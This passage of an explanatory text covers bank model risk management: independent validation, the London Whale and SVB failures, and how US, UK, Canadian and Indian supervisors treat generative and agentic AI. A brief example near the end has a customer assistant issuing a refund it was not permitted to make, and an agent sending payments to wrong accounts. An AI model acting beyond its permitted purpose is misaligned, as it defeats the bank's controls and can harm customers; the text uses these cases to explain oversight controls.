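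Control staff measure model risk, set limits and manage the independent validation. They tell users and senior managers about problems and provide a plan for correcting them. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. In a large bank, they typically belong to an independent risk management department. The OCC thought access to the board of directors helped the department stay independent, because it could take a disagreement with the lending unit to the board.

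The board is ultimately responsible for model risk management but usually delegates the work to senior managers. The agencies expected those managers to assign competent staff, make sure that effective challenge took place and act promptly on findings. The agencies also expected directors to make sure that the bank's total model risk stayed within the level the board was willing to accept.

Control staff also decide on temporary exceptions, with the deadlines and limits on use that the agencies expected. Suppose the lending unit wants to use the default model before the holiday season, but validation will not be finished until spring. Control staff might allow the unit to make up to 1,000 loans of no more than $5,000 each over six months, so the bank would lend at most $5 million using the unvalidated model. The deadline works better if permission ends automatically, because the unit then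 has to ask for an extension.

A bank can hire an outside firm to validate models or to help with compliance and internal audit. The firm may bring expertise and a fresh view, but the bank has to pay the firm and give it time to understand the bank's data and systems. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a clear written scope for the work. They also wanted someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the results, verify that the firm had done everything it agreed to, and follow up on any problems it found.

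The scope of an outside firm's review can determine what it finds. If the bank asks the firm only to confirm that the default model's code is correct, the firm may do so perfectly and never look at how the developers classified the 800 loans. The agencies therefore expected a bank that hired a firm for only part of the validation to arrange the rest itself.

### Checking the validators

A bank's internal audit department tests whether the bank's controls work and reports to the board or its delegate. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted it to evaluate the whole system of model risk management without repeating the validators' work. Auditors were to verify that validations were done on time, that the model inventory was complete and that the limits on models were effective. They were also to judge whether the validators were objective, competent and senior enough, and had the right incentives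 to report problems. The agencies expected auditors to review outside firms' validations as rigorously as the bank's own.

For example, an auditor might select 20 models from the inventory and trace each validation finding to its resolution. If the validators approved the default model for salaried applicants only, the auditor could search recent loans for self-employed borrowers. The auditor could also ask the lending unit which tools it uses and compare the answers with the inventory. Auditors don't need to estimate the formula again to do any of this, but they need to know enough about modeling to recognize a superficial review.

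Some banks have auditors do part of the validation. The agencies did not want those auditors to help assess the overall system, because they would be judging their own work. According to the OCC, many banks hire outside firms for internal audit, often because their own auditors lack the technical skills. A bank that used the same firm for validation and audit would have a similar conflict unless it kept the two teams apart.

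Bank examiners check the validators from outside the bank. The OCC's handbook directed them to assess whether the people who challenged models had explicit authority, standing and support from senior managers. Examiners generally judged validation by its documentation, the problems it identified and what managers did about them. The OCC noted that board minutes could also provide evidence if they showed that directors understood the risks and discussed significant problems.

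A job title is weak evidence of a validator's influence. Better evidence, which the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested, is a pattern of cases in which the bank appropriately changed a model or its use because of validation. For the default model, the record might show that validators found the 800 misclassified loans in March, the lending unit objected in April, and the developers corrected the data in June before the bank approved the model.

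If validators review 40 models in a year and none of them changes, the models may all have been sound, or the validators may have been too timid or too weak to change them. A long list of changes could be mostly corrections to documentation. A respected validation unit may even have fewer changes to show, because developers fix likely problems before submitting a model. The most useful evidence of validators' influence is a change that was costly to the model's owner and that the owner opposed. If the bank has never restricted a profitable model over its owner's objection, its validators may have little influence, whatever their formal authority.

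### The 2026 wording

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC kept effective challenge in 2026 but described it more briefly. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve letter that carries the joint text, says that the people who challenge a model have appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. These closely match the three conditions from 2011, except that independence has replaced the broader idea of incentives.

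| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Validators' independence | Generally no role in developing or using the model, and no stake in the result | Enough independence to remain objective |
| Validators' pay | Banks can tie it to the quality of validation | No mention |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | Challengers have the standing and influence to bring about change |
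| Internal audit | Should assess the whole system | Generally assesses the system at banks that include audit in model risk management |
| Users' criticism | Helpful, but partial and weaker when results favor the user | Helpful |

The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". They still mentioned conflicts of interest, such as when developers and validators have different incentives.

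One interpretation is that the agencies loosened their expectations. In *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that the agencies had shortened their discussion of independence and replaced specific duties for boards, such as reviewing policies every year, with a general remark about clear responsibilities. It concluded that banks now have "considerable discretion" in designing their programs. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor of policy templates, agreed that rigor matters more than reporting lines but called the new wording "a regulatory invitation to weaken structures" that banks already have. Because the agencies said they would not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, a bank that merged its validators into the development team would not face criticism for that alone.

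Others see less emphasis on how validation is organized and more on how well it is done. In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, the risk practitioner Kevin Oden argued that validation by outside firms can be defensible if the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge developers. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG described a shift away from "rigid organizational design" toward rigor that a bank can demonstrate. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* similarly stressed the quality of the review over strict organizational independence. KPMG and Management Solutions advise banks, so they have some commercial interest in an interpretation that gives their clients more options.

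There is a good argument for emphasizing substance, though, because a separate department that approves everything provides no challenge, while a skilled outsider with the chief executive's support may provide a lot. The emphasis was not new, since the Federal Reserve and OCC had told banks in 2011 to judge independence by actions and outcomes. Supervisors may also continue to care about independence in practice. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* tells regional and community banks to expect continued attention to whether validation is "sufficiently independent and technically capable".

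Rigor is harder to check than reporting structure. An examiner can learn who reports to whom from an organization chart, but to find out whether a validation was done well, the examiner has to read the report closely and perhaps question the validators. A standard based on rigor therefore requires more of internal auditors and examiners. The OCC withdrew its handbook in April 2026, so its examiners lost their detailed instructions for assessing validators.

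The OCC and FDIC's August rule directs examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). This could make it harder for examiners to act on poor validation early. If they discovered the 800 misclassified loans before many borrowers had defaulted, the finding might not meet the new standard for a matter requiring attention.

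## Has independent validation worked in banks?

Investigators have documented several cases in which a bank's checks on its models failed, but there is very little evidence about how often those checks have prevented a loss. An official inquiry can explain in detail how a check failed, because investigators can read emails and question staff. However, they usually investigate only banks that have lost a lot of money. Statistical studies cover many banks, including healthy ones, but economists working from loan records cannot see what the validators did.

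### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. Its traders in London built a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance against borrowers defaulting. The trades were large enough to move world markets, and the press called them the "London Whale" trades. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The 2011 guidance had been in force for about nine months when the trouble began.

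The office had a limit of $95 million on its one-day value-at-risk (VaR) at 95 percent confidence, and the bank as a whole had a limit of $125 million. On January 16, 2012, the traders' purchases pushed both figures over their limits. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary bankwide limit of $140 million rather than ordering the traders to reduce their positions. According to the email asking for their approval, a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44 percent.

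Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who had never designed a VaR model, built the new one. His supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, oversaw the portfolio's trading. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo had proposed reducing the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of the reduction to come from changing models. In January he told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Hagan told the subcommittee that he had felt rushed.

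The traders did have an argument for a new model. Hagan pointed out that losses should exceed a 95 percent VaR on about five days in 100, but the bank's losses had not done so once in the previous year. If each day were independent, the chance of no exceptions in 250 days would be 0.95^250, or about three in a million, so the old model probably overstated risk. But this record covered the whole bank, in a year before the traders greatly expanded their portfolio. The new model still had to be tested on that portfolio to show that it was suitable.

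The Model Review Group, which belonged to the bank's risk division and not to the trading office, reviewed the model. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the group independent. The group found mathematical and operational problems, including a manual process that relied on "error prone" spreadsheets. It asked the developers for plans to fix the problems and for completion dates, but the developers never set the dates or finished the work.

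JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. For this model, the reviewers did only limited back-testing, because the office lacked the data for more, and did not compare the two models' results. The bank approved the model on January 30. In a January 2013 report that the subcommittee quotes, the bank's own task force found some evidence that the reviewers had worked faster because of the pressure and might have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

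The office's reported VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million. Staff had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million at the same time, which would have left the traders $4 million of room, but the bank kept it at $95 million, which left them $29 million. By the end of March, they had expanded the portfolio's net face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. On April 6, the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one, about twice the limit. Dimon later told Congress that the new model "allowed them to take more risk and it contributed to what happened".

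The bank also ran the model badly. Hagan typed data into several spreadsheets every trading day, which often took hours. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility and lowered the VaR.

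Spreadsheet errors are common, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) used the case to warn about them. A reviewer could have caught this error by working through a single pair of rates by hand. The office's reported risk had also halved while its traders were adding positions. That was a reason to investigate even without opening the spreadsheet, but the subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers asked why.

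The bank had a second risk measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. This estimate rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February. One of the office's risk managers told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked "like garbage". The portfolio eventually lost $6.2 billion, though the close match is partly a coincidence, since the measure described an extreme scenario and the losses came in fairly calm markets. Still, the estimate had tripled in seven weeks, which called for an explanation, and the office's staff mainly attacked the measure.

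Of the three conditions of effective challenge, influence was most clearly missing. The reviewers found serious problems but did not stop the model from being used before the developers had fixed them. The OCC later judged that the unfinished plans contained essential requirements that the office should have met before using the model. Competence, or at least thoroughness, was also lacking, since nobody compared the two models or caught the faulty formula. Incentives were weak in the model's development and operation, because Hagan did both and reported to a manager who wanted a lower figure.

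Better validation might not have prevented the whole loss. Some traders concealed losses by misstating the value of their positions, and the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found that the bank's control over those valuations was ineffective. But the subcommittee concluded that enforcing the original VaR limit would have reduced the losses and perhaps prevented them. It also criticized the OCC, which had received copies of the bank's emails about the new model and asked no questions. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model change that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk.

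### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money, and it had put much of that money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and depositors began to withdraw their money.

Banks measure this kind of risk partly by estimating how a change in interest rates would affect their economic value of equity, which is the value of their assets minus the value of their liabilities. The estimate depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will keep their money there. Deposits that stay at a low interest rate become more valuable to a bank when market rates rise, which offsets some of its losses on securities.

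Suppose a bank has $100 billion in bonds and $90 billion in deposits. The bonds have a duration of five years, so they lose about 5 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates rise two points, the bank loses about $10 billion on its bonds. If it assumes a duration of two years for its deposits, it counts an offsetting gain of 4 percent of $90 billion, or $3.6 billion, and reports a potential loss of $6.4 billion. If it assumes four years instead, the gain doubles to $7.2 billion and the reported loss falls to $2.8 billion. If the bank's loss limit is $5 billion, the longer assumption brings it within the limit, even though its bonds and depositors are the same.

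In April 2022, SVB changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer. It had been breaching its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, SVB dealt with the breach by adopting "counterintuitive modeling assumptions" about the duration of its deposits instead of managing the risk. The change was counterintuitive because rising rates give depositors more reason to move their money. SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates, and it adopted less conservative assumptions in its tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes both changes in assumptions as ways of reducing measured risk without fully addressing the risk itself.

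On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities and would record a $1.8 billion loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Depositors who can leave that quickly don't provide the stable funding that a long deposit duration implies.

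At SVB, incentives were the most obvious missing condition. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and equity returns, with no measure of risk, which gave them a financial reason to accept an assumption that let them avoid costly changes. Influence was also weak. Staff reported the repeated breaches to the board's risk committee, but *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article on Risk.net, quotes the Federal Reserve as finding "no evidence the full board" was aware of them. These findings concern managers and directors, so they are only indirect evidence about validation, but a validator who objected to the new assumption would have been working for managers who benefited from it.

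Supervisors were also slow to act. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* mentions an internal report from the last quarter of 2021 that noted SVB's breach of its economic-value limits. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners saw weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but raised them only as advice or verbal observations. They issued a formal finding in November 2022, four months before the bank failed, telling SVB that its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable".

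SVB would have owned the same securities and had the same depositors without the assumption, so the assumption did not cause the failure by itself. Like JPMorgan, SVB had a working measure that showed too much risk, and it changed the measure when it could have changed its positions. Validating material changes before use is supposed to prevent this.

### Do banks understate risk to save capital?

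JPMorgan and SVB might be exceptions, so evidence from larger groups of banks is useful. When a bank's own model helps set its capital requirement, a lower estimate of risk lets the bank hold less capital. Economists have tested whether banks underestimate risk for this reason.

*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans from German banks. In 2007, Germany began allowing banks to use their own credit models to calculate capital requirements. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time, so for a while the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones, where its own estimates did not affect the capital requirement. Comparing the two groups of loans helps separate the effect of the rules from differences between banks.

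In a 2016 version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the default rates banks estimated for regulatory purposes were systematically 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. On 10,000 loans, that is 50 to 100 more defaults than predicted. Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans covered by their own models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their regulatory estimates implied. The 2022 version adds that underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it.

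An error of one percentage point in a bank's estimate of the chance of default can reduce the capital it must hold by about 20 percent. Under the Basel II formula for loans to companies, with standard assumptions about losses and maturity, a loan with a 2 percent chance of default gets a risk weight of about 115 percent. If the bank estimates the chance at 1 percent, the weight falls to about 92 percent. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank then has to hold $7.40 of capital instead of $9.20 for every $100 it lends.

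Banks might underestimate defaults by accident, especially if their data come from good years. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, addressed this by looking at US syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to the same borrower. Because the banks estimate the same company's chance of default at the same time, a recession or an unlucky year cannot explain why one bank's figure is consistently lower than another's.

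The researchers found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across whole portfolios, the difference in the estimated probability of default was as large as one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as 33 percent. For example, a bank with a true ratio of 9 percent could report 12 percent. The effect was stronger for loans that were larger, riskier or harder for outsiders to assess. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan interest rates, so they seem to have been less informative as well as too low.

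Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked at trading instead of lending. They counted how often large banks' trading losses exceeded the banks' own VaR figures. When a bank's equity capital fell, the bank had substantially more of these excess losses in the following quarter, and the effect was greatest when the whole financial system was under stress.

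Turbulent markets could produce this pattern without any manipulation, because they reduce a bank's capital and cause losses that a model based on calmer months did not predict. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the zones of the Basel back-test. An additional exception does not raise a bank's capital requirement in the green zone but does in the next one, so banks' incentive to underreport changes at the boundary in a way that market conditions do not. The results supported the view that banks were trying to save capital.

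These studies test models under incentive pressure and don't test validation directly. Banks had to validate the models, and supervisors had approved many of them for setting capital, so the two checks together evidently did not remove the bias. But the studies don't compare banks with strong and weak validation, and nobody knows how large the bias would have been without the checks. Validators may have reduced an error of, say, three points to one, or made no difference.

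The studies also measure regulatory models, where a bank saves capital by underestimating default. The same mistake in a model that sets interest rates would lose the bank money. The German banks' higher loan rates fit this distinction. A validator's job is presumably easier when the business also wants an accurate answer, so these results may overstate how biased banks' models are in general.

### Direct evidence about validation

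Few people have studied validation directly. In 2015, the Federal Reserve's inspector general evaluated how the central bank validated the models it used in its own stress tests. The recommendations, which covered matters such as staffing and the model inventory, show that even the organization that wrote the 2011 guidance had trouble following it perfectly. But the evaluation did not measure whether validation had made the stress tests more accurate.

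Practitioners have mostly published information about how much work validation takes. Brown and colleagues' figure of four to eight weeks per validation helps a bank plan its budget, but the bank could spend eight weeks on a model and miss its main fault. The number of findings isn't a much better measure of whether validation works, because a missing page of documentation and a formula that halves volatility might each count as one finding. No published study appears to compare losses at otherwise similar banks with strong and weak validation.

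Such a study would be difficult because serious model failures are rare. Suppose a bank has 100 important models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious loss in a given year. If failures are independent, the bank has a 37 percent chance of getting through the year without one. If good validation halves each model's risk, that chance rises to 61 percent. Even with an improvement this large, a single year without a failure would be weak evidence that validation had reduced the risk. Failures also tend to cluster, as they did in 2007-2009, so several quiet years may only mean that markets were calm.

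Banks also validate their riskiest models most thoroughly. A simple comparison might therefore find that carefully validated models fail more often than models that nobody examined closely, just as hospital patients are sicker than other people. When validation works best, it also prevents the failures that researchers could have studied. If a validator makes the developers correct the 800 misclassified loans in the default model, the bank never makes the bad loans that the original version would have approved.

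A bank could still collect better evidence than it usually has by running the developers' first version of the default model alongside the corrected one, as banks do when they change a model. This would show how much the validators' correction helped. JPMorgan's old and new VaR figures allow a similar comparison, though people outside the bank saw them only after the losses.

A bank could also test its validators by planting errors. It could insert one serious fault into each of 50 test models and ask validators who don't know about the faults to review them. If they found 35, their detection rate would be 70 percent, and the bank could see which kinds of fault they tended to miss. This would measure how well validators find faults, but not whether their findings change what the bank does. JPMorgan's reviewers recognized several faults in the VaR model before they approved it, so a high score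 would not have revealed the bank's main problem.

### Paperwork and delay

Bankers often complain that validation produces a lot of paperwork and delays useful models. The workload is large. If each validation takes four to eight weeks, a bank with 150 stress-test models needs 600 to 1,200 weeks of validation. To finish within a year, it would have to run 12 to 23 validations at a time, in addition to checking its other models.

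Delay can also increase risk. A bank waiting for approval of a better model has to keep using the old one or make decisions without a model. Developers may avoid improving a model if even a small change leads to months of review. Documenting minor models also takes skilled validators' time away from important ones.

The usual reply is that the effort should depend on what is at stake. If a validation costs $250,000 and a flawed model could lose $50 million, the validation breaks even if it reduces the chance of that loss by half a percentage point. The same validation could never be worthwhile for a model that chooses which customers get a brochure and could waste at most $200,000. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC moved toward this approach in their 2026 guidance.

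Rushing the new model was expensive for JPMorgan. If the bank had run the old and new models side by side for a few months, as it normally did, reviewers would have seen the gap between them grow from $66 million in late January to $124 million in early April. If the bank considered the new model urgent, it could have used it with the lower limit that staff had recommended. Either option would have cost far less than the $6.2 billion it lost. However, the right delay is easy to pick in hindsight, and most rushed models do not lead to losses on that scale.

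SVB provides some support for the complaint. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve found that its board often treated resolving them as a compliance exercise. More findings probably would not have helped unless someone had made the bank's managers act on them.

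## Do banks and their supervisors apply the template to language models?

US bank supervisors left language models out of the guidance they issued in April 2026. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for language models, which borrows a lot from model risk management but imposes no new duties on banks. Supervisors in the UK, Canada and India have instead written documents on model risk that are broad enough to cover AI. Banks can use many of their existing tests on a language model, but some tests become weaker when a vendor built the model and keeps changing it.

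### What the 2026 guidance covers

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC now define a model more narrowly. It must be a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach", and it must use theories from statistics, economics or finance to produce quantitative estimates from data. The agencies now exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a branch's loans, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also included methods based on mathematical theory.

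A bank could easily take this too far by exempting everything it keeps in a spreadsheet. JPMorgan ran its faulty value-at-risk model in spreadsheets, but it would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory to estimate losses.

The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk. In 2011 it included damage to a bank's reputation, but in 2026 they defined it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A chatbot that misleads customers about their rights might cost the bank little money at first, so it fits the older definition better.

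The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC set its threshold at $1 billion in 2017. Banks below $30 billion can still find the guidance relevant if their models are unusually numerous or complex, or if they do business that community banks traditionally don't. The OCC had already begun to ease its expectations for small banks in 2025, when it told them that its guidance did not require annual model validation, according to its April 2026 bulletin.

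The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images. Agentic AI can also take actions, such as opening an account or sending a payment, with limited human direction. A language model that drafts a reply to a customer is generative, and it becomes part of an agentic system if the bank lets it send the reply and refund a fee.

The agencies explained that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that estimates the chance that a card payment is fraudulent.

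Some uses are hard to classify. Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application and asks for the applicant's chance of default. The model serves the same purpose as an ordinary default model, but it is generative. The footnote's exclusion depends on the type of model rather than its use, so this one would apparently fall outside the guidance, although the guidance would apply to a traditional formula that estimated the same number.

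Even without the footnote, many uses of language models, such as writing answers to customers, would have been hard to fit into the definition because it requires a quantitative estimate. The 2011 definition also required one.

### How binding was the guidance?

The agencies wrote in 2026 that they would not criticize a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. This followed from the 2021 rule on the role of guidance, but they had never said it so plainly in a text on model risk. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice, a term that the OCC and FDIC narrowed in August.

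The status of the 2011 guidance was less clear. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. Its definition of "rule" includes many statements of policy, so the finding did not make the guidance binding on banks, but it supported the complaint that supervisors had issued something with the effects of a rule without following the procedure for one. The agencies kept using the guidance until they replaced it in 2026.

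When they replaced it, the agencies said they planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The exclusion may therefore not be final.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

Six and a half months later, on November 4, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. The name comes from a presidential executive order and does not mean the systems are smarter than people. The framework covers technologies the government previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots.

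The OCC (2026) said its framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already covered other models. The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars, and human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unsuitable | Risk classification |
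| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls keep working | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

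A bank that already follows the 2011 or 2026 guidance would recognize most of this. The OCC presented the framework as a supplement to existing practices, told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and said it expected to update the framework regularly. It also disclosed that it had used AI to help prepare the text and that a human had reviewed and approved it.

The OCC worded its suggestions as steps a bank "may" or "could" take. It does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary. But Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), from another law firm, notes that examiners may refer to the framework in upcoming examinations. Banks therefore have a reason to prepare answers to the questions examiners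 are likely to ask, even if no rule requires it. The law firms also have a reason to stress possible questions from examiners, since they sell advice on how to prepare.

### Rating a use of AI by its consequences

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggested that high-consequence uses may justify less autonomy, more direct human oversight and "more independent validation". The technology's sophistication matters less. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced language model that only helps employees write drafts.

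The framework has four illustrative risk tiers, with Tier 1 the most critical. According to Steptoe, seven factors help examiners rate a use:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- how sensitive the data are
- how well the bank can explain the output
- where the system comes from

Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC gave real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of Tier 2. Tier 2 also includes messages an agent sends to customers on its own initiative. Tier 4 is for uses that a person fully controls and that expose no customer or financial data.

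The same language model can therefore belong to different tiers. If it summarizes a loan application for an officer who makes the decision, the use would resemble the OCC's Tier 2 example. If the bank lets it approve or refuse applicants within seconds, the use would move to Tier 1. In the April guidance, the agencies rated traditional models by exposure and purpose, which would not clearly separate these two uses. Both affect the same loans for the same purpose, but a person makes the decision in the first.

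The OCC did not give a formula for combining the factors or a fixed set of controls for each tier, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Banks can therefore adapt controls to their business, but two examiners could reasonably put the same system in different tiers.

Human oversight can also be weaker than it looks. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. Either person needs enough information, authority and time to stop a mistake. If an employee had to approve 400 letters to customers in an eight-hour day, the bank could truthfully report that a human approved every letter, but the employee would have an average of 72 seconds for each one, even without breaks. That is enough time to notice a rude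 sentence but probably not to check a customer's payment history.

### Permitted use in terms a bank can test

The OCC started with a written purpose, which supervisors also expected of banks in 2011. Before a bank deploys a system, or after a material change, it may document what the system is and is not for, who can use it, which data it can access, and when a person has to review or suspend it.

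According to *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the OCC suggested stating these limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". "Helps customers with their accounts" is a general capability description. A more testable statement would be that an assistant can answer questions about fees and schedule appointments but cannot waive a fee, issue a refund or accept liability for a claim. Mayer Brown would draft a provider's contract this way.

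The OCC also wrote that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a failure of control "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". For example, the assistant, which is not allowed to make refunds, might refund a $35 fee that the bank charged by mistake. The customer was owed the money, but if the bank checked only the result, it would miss that its restriction had failed, and the assistant might next refund $3,500 to a fraudster.

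An agent that exceeds its purpose resembles a credit score used for the wrong applicants, such as the self-employed. Bank staff choose which applicants to score, so a bank looking for misuse of a score has to watch its staff. An agent may exceed its purpose without any employee telling it to, so the bank has to watch the system as well.

A tool's purpose can also change gradually, even if nobody alters the software. Employees might begin using an internal research assistant to answer customers' questions because it is faster than searching the bank's manuals. The OCC noted that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it reaches customers or influences decisions. To help banks notice such changes, it suggested an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions and monitoring.

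### When one validation is not enough

A traditional loan-default model gives the same applicant the same score until somebody changes the formula or the inputs. A language model often picks from several likely continuations, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. Its behavior can also change when its vendor updates it or when an employee edits its prompt (the instructions and other text it receives). According to Steptoe, the OCC recognized that traditional "point-in-time validation may be insufficient" for such systems.

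A single test is less informative when a model's answers vary. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong overdraft fee 5 percent of the time in response to a particular wording of the question. Validators who ask the question once have a 95 percent chance of getting a correct answer. If they ask it 20 times, and each answer is independent, their chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. They would have to ask about 60 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error.

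Computers can repeat tests easily, so validators can do this for many questions. Changes over time are harder to handle, because even a good test result applies only to the version tested. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the OCC treats some principles of model risk management as useful for AI and adapts the scope, frequency and independence of the work. How a bank adapts them may depend on the consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, how much its outputs vary, and whether it relies on a third party.

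The OCC suggested that monitoring cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An assistant that answers 200,000 questions a month with 99.95 percent accuracy still gives 100 wrong answers. If most of these overstate a fee by a few cents, the bank can correct them easily. If ten tell customers they can skip a mortgage payment, the bank has a serious problem that the accuracy rate doesn't show.

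Banks also need different alarms for agents, because ordinary technology monitoring can detect crashes and slowdowns but may miss an agent that runs normally while sending payments to the wrong accounts. The OCC mentions controls for such cases, such as limits on how fast an agent can act, circuit breakers that stop it automatically under set conditions, and kill switches that let staff shut it down. For example, a bank might block an agent after it sends 20 payments in a minute and require an employee to review them before it can continue.

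For independent review, the OCC built on effective challenge and internal audit. According to the National Law Review, the OCC noted that uses that have serious consequences, change quickly or are highly autonomous may need more frequent or more thorough audit or independent challenge. This puts some emphasis back on independence, seven months after the agencies had shortened their discussion of it for traditional models. But the OCC set no minimum frequency and did not require a separate validation unit.

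### Supervisors who kept AI inside model risk management

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, avoided the question of whether text counts as an estimate by defining a model to include qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. The definition appears in its 2023 supervisory statement SS1/23, which does not exempt generative AI. Independent validation is one of the statement's five principles. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

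Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions went further in its Guideline E-23, which it published in final form in September 2025. The guideline includes AI and machine learning methods in its definition of a model and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. It takes effect in May 2027, so there is no experience yet of how well it works.

India's central bank issued its final guidance on model risk in December 2026. The guidance covers generative and agentic AI and adds safeguards for them, such as human oversight and verification of outputs, according to Business Standard's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (2026). Like the US agencies, the bank excluded software that follows fixed rules without any underlying statistical, economic or financial theory.

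| | Text or actions by generative AI | Application |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies' 2026 guidance | Excluded | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; no criticism for non-compliance alone |
| OCC's 2026 framework | Main subject | Examiners of banks that the OCC supervises; no new requirements |
| UK's SS1/23 | Not exempt; qualitative outputs count | Banks with approved internal capital models, since May 2024 |
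| Canada's E-23 | Not exempt; AI methods count | Federally regulated banks and insurers, from May 2027 |
| India's 2026 guidance | Included, with extra safeguards | Firms that the central bank regulates |

With a broad definition, a UK bank can tell whether the supervisor's principles on model risk apply to a credit tool without first deciding whether the tool is generative. But validators trained on statistical models may apply their usual tests to systems for which those tests mean little. India's approach of keeping one framework and adding requirements for AI seems a reasonable compromise, though it is too new for anyone to know how banks will carry it out.

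### Validating a fee assistant

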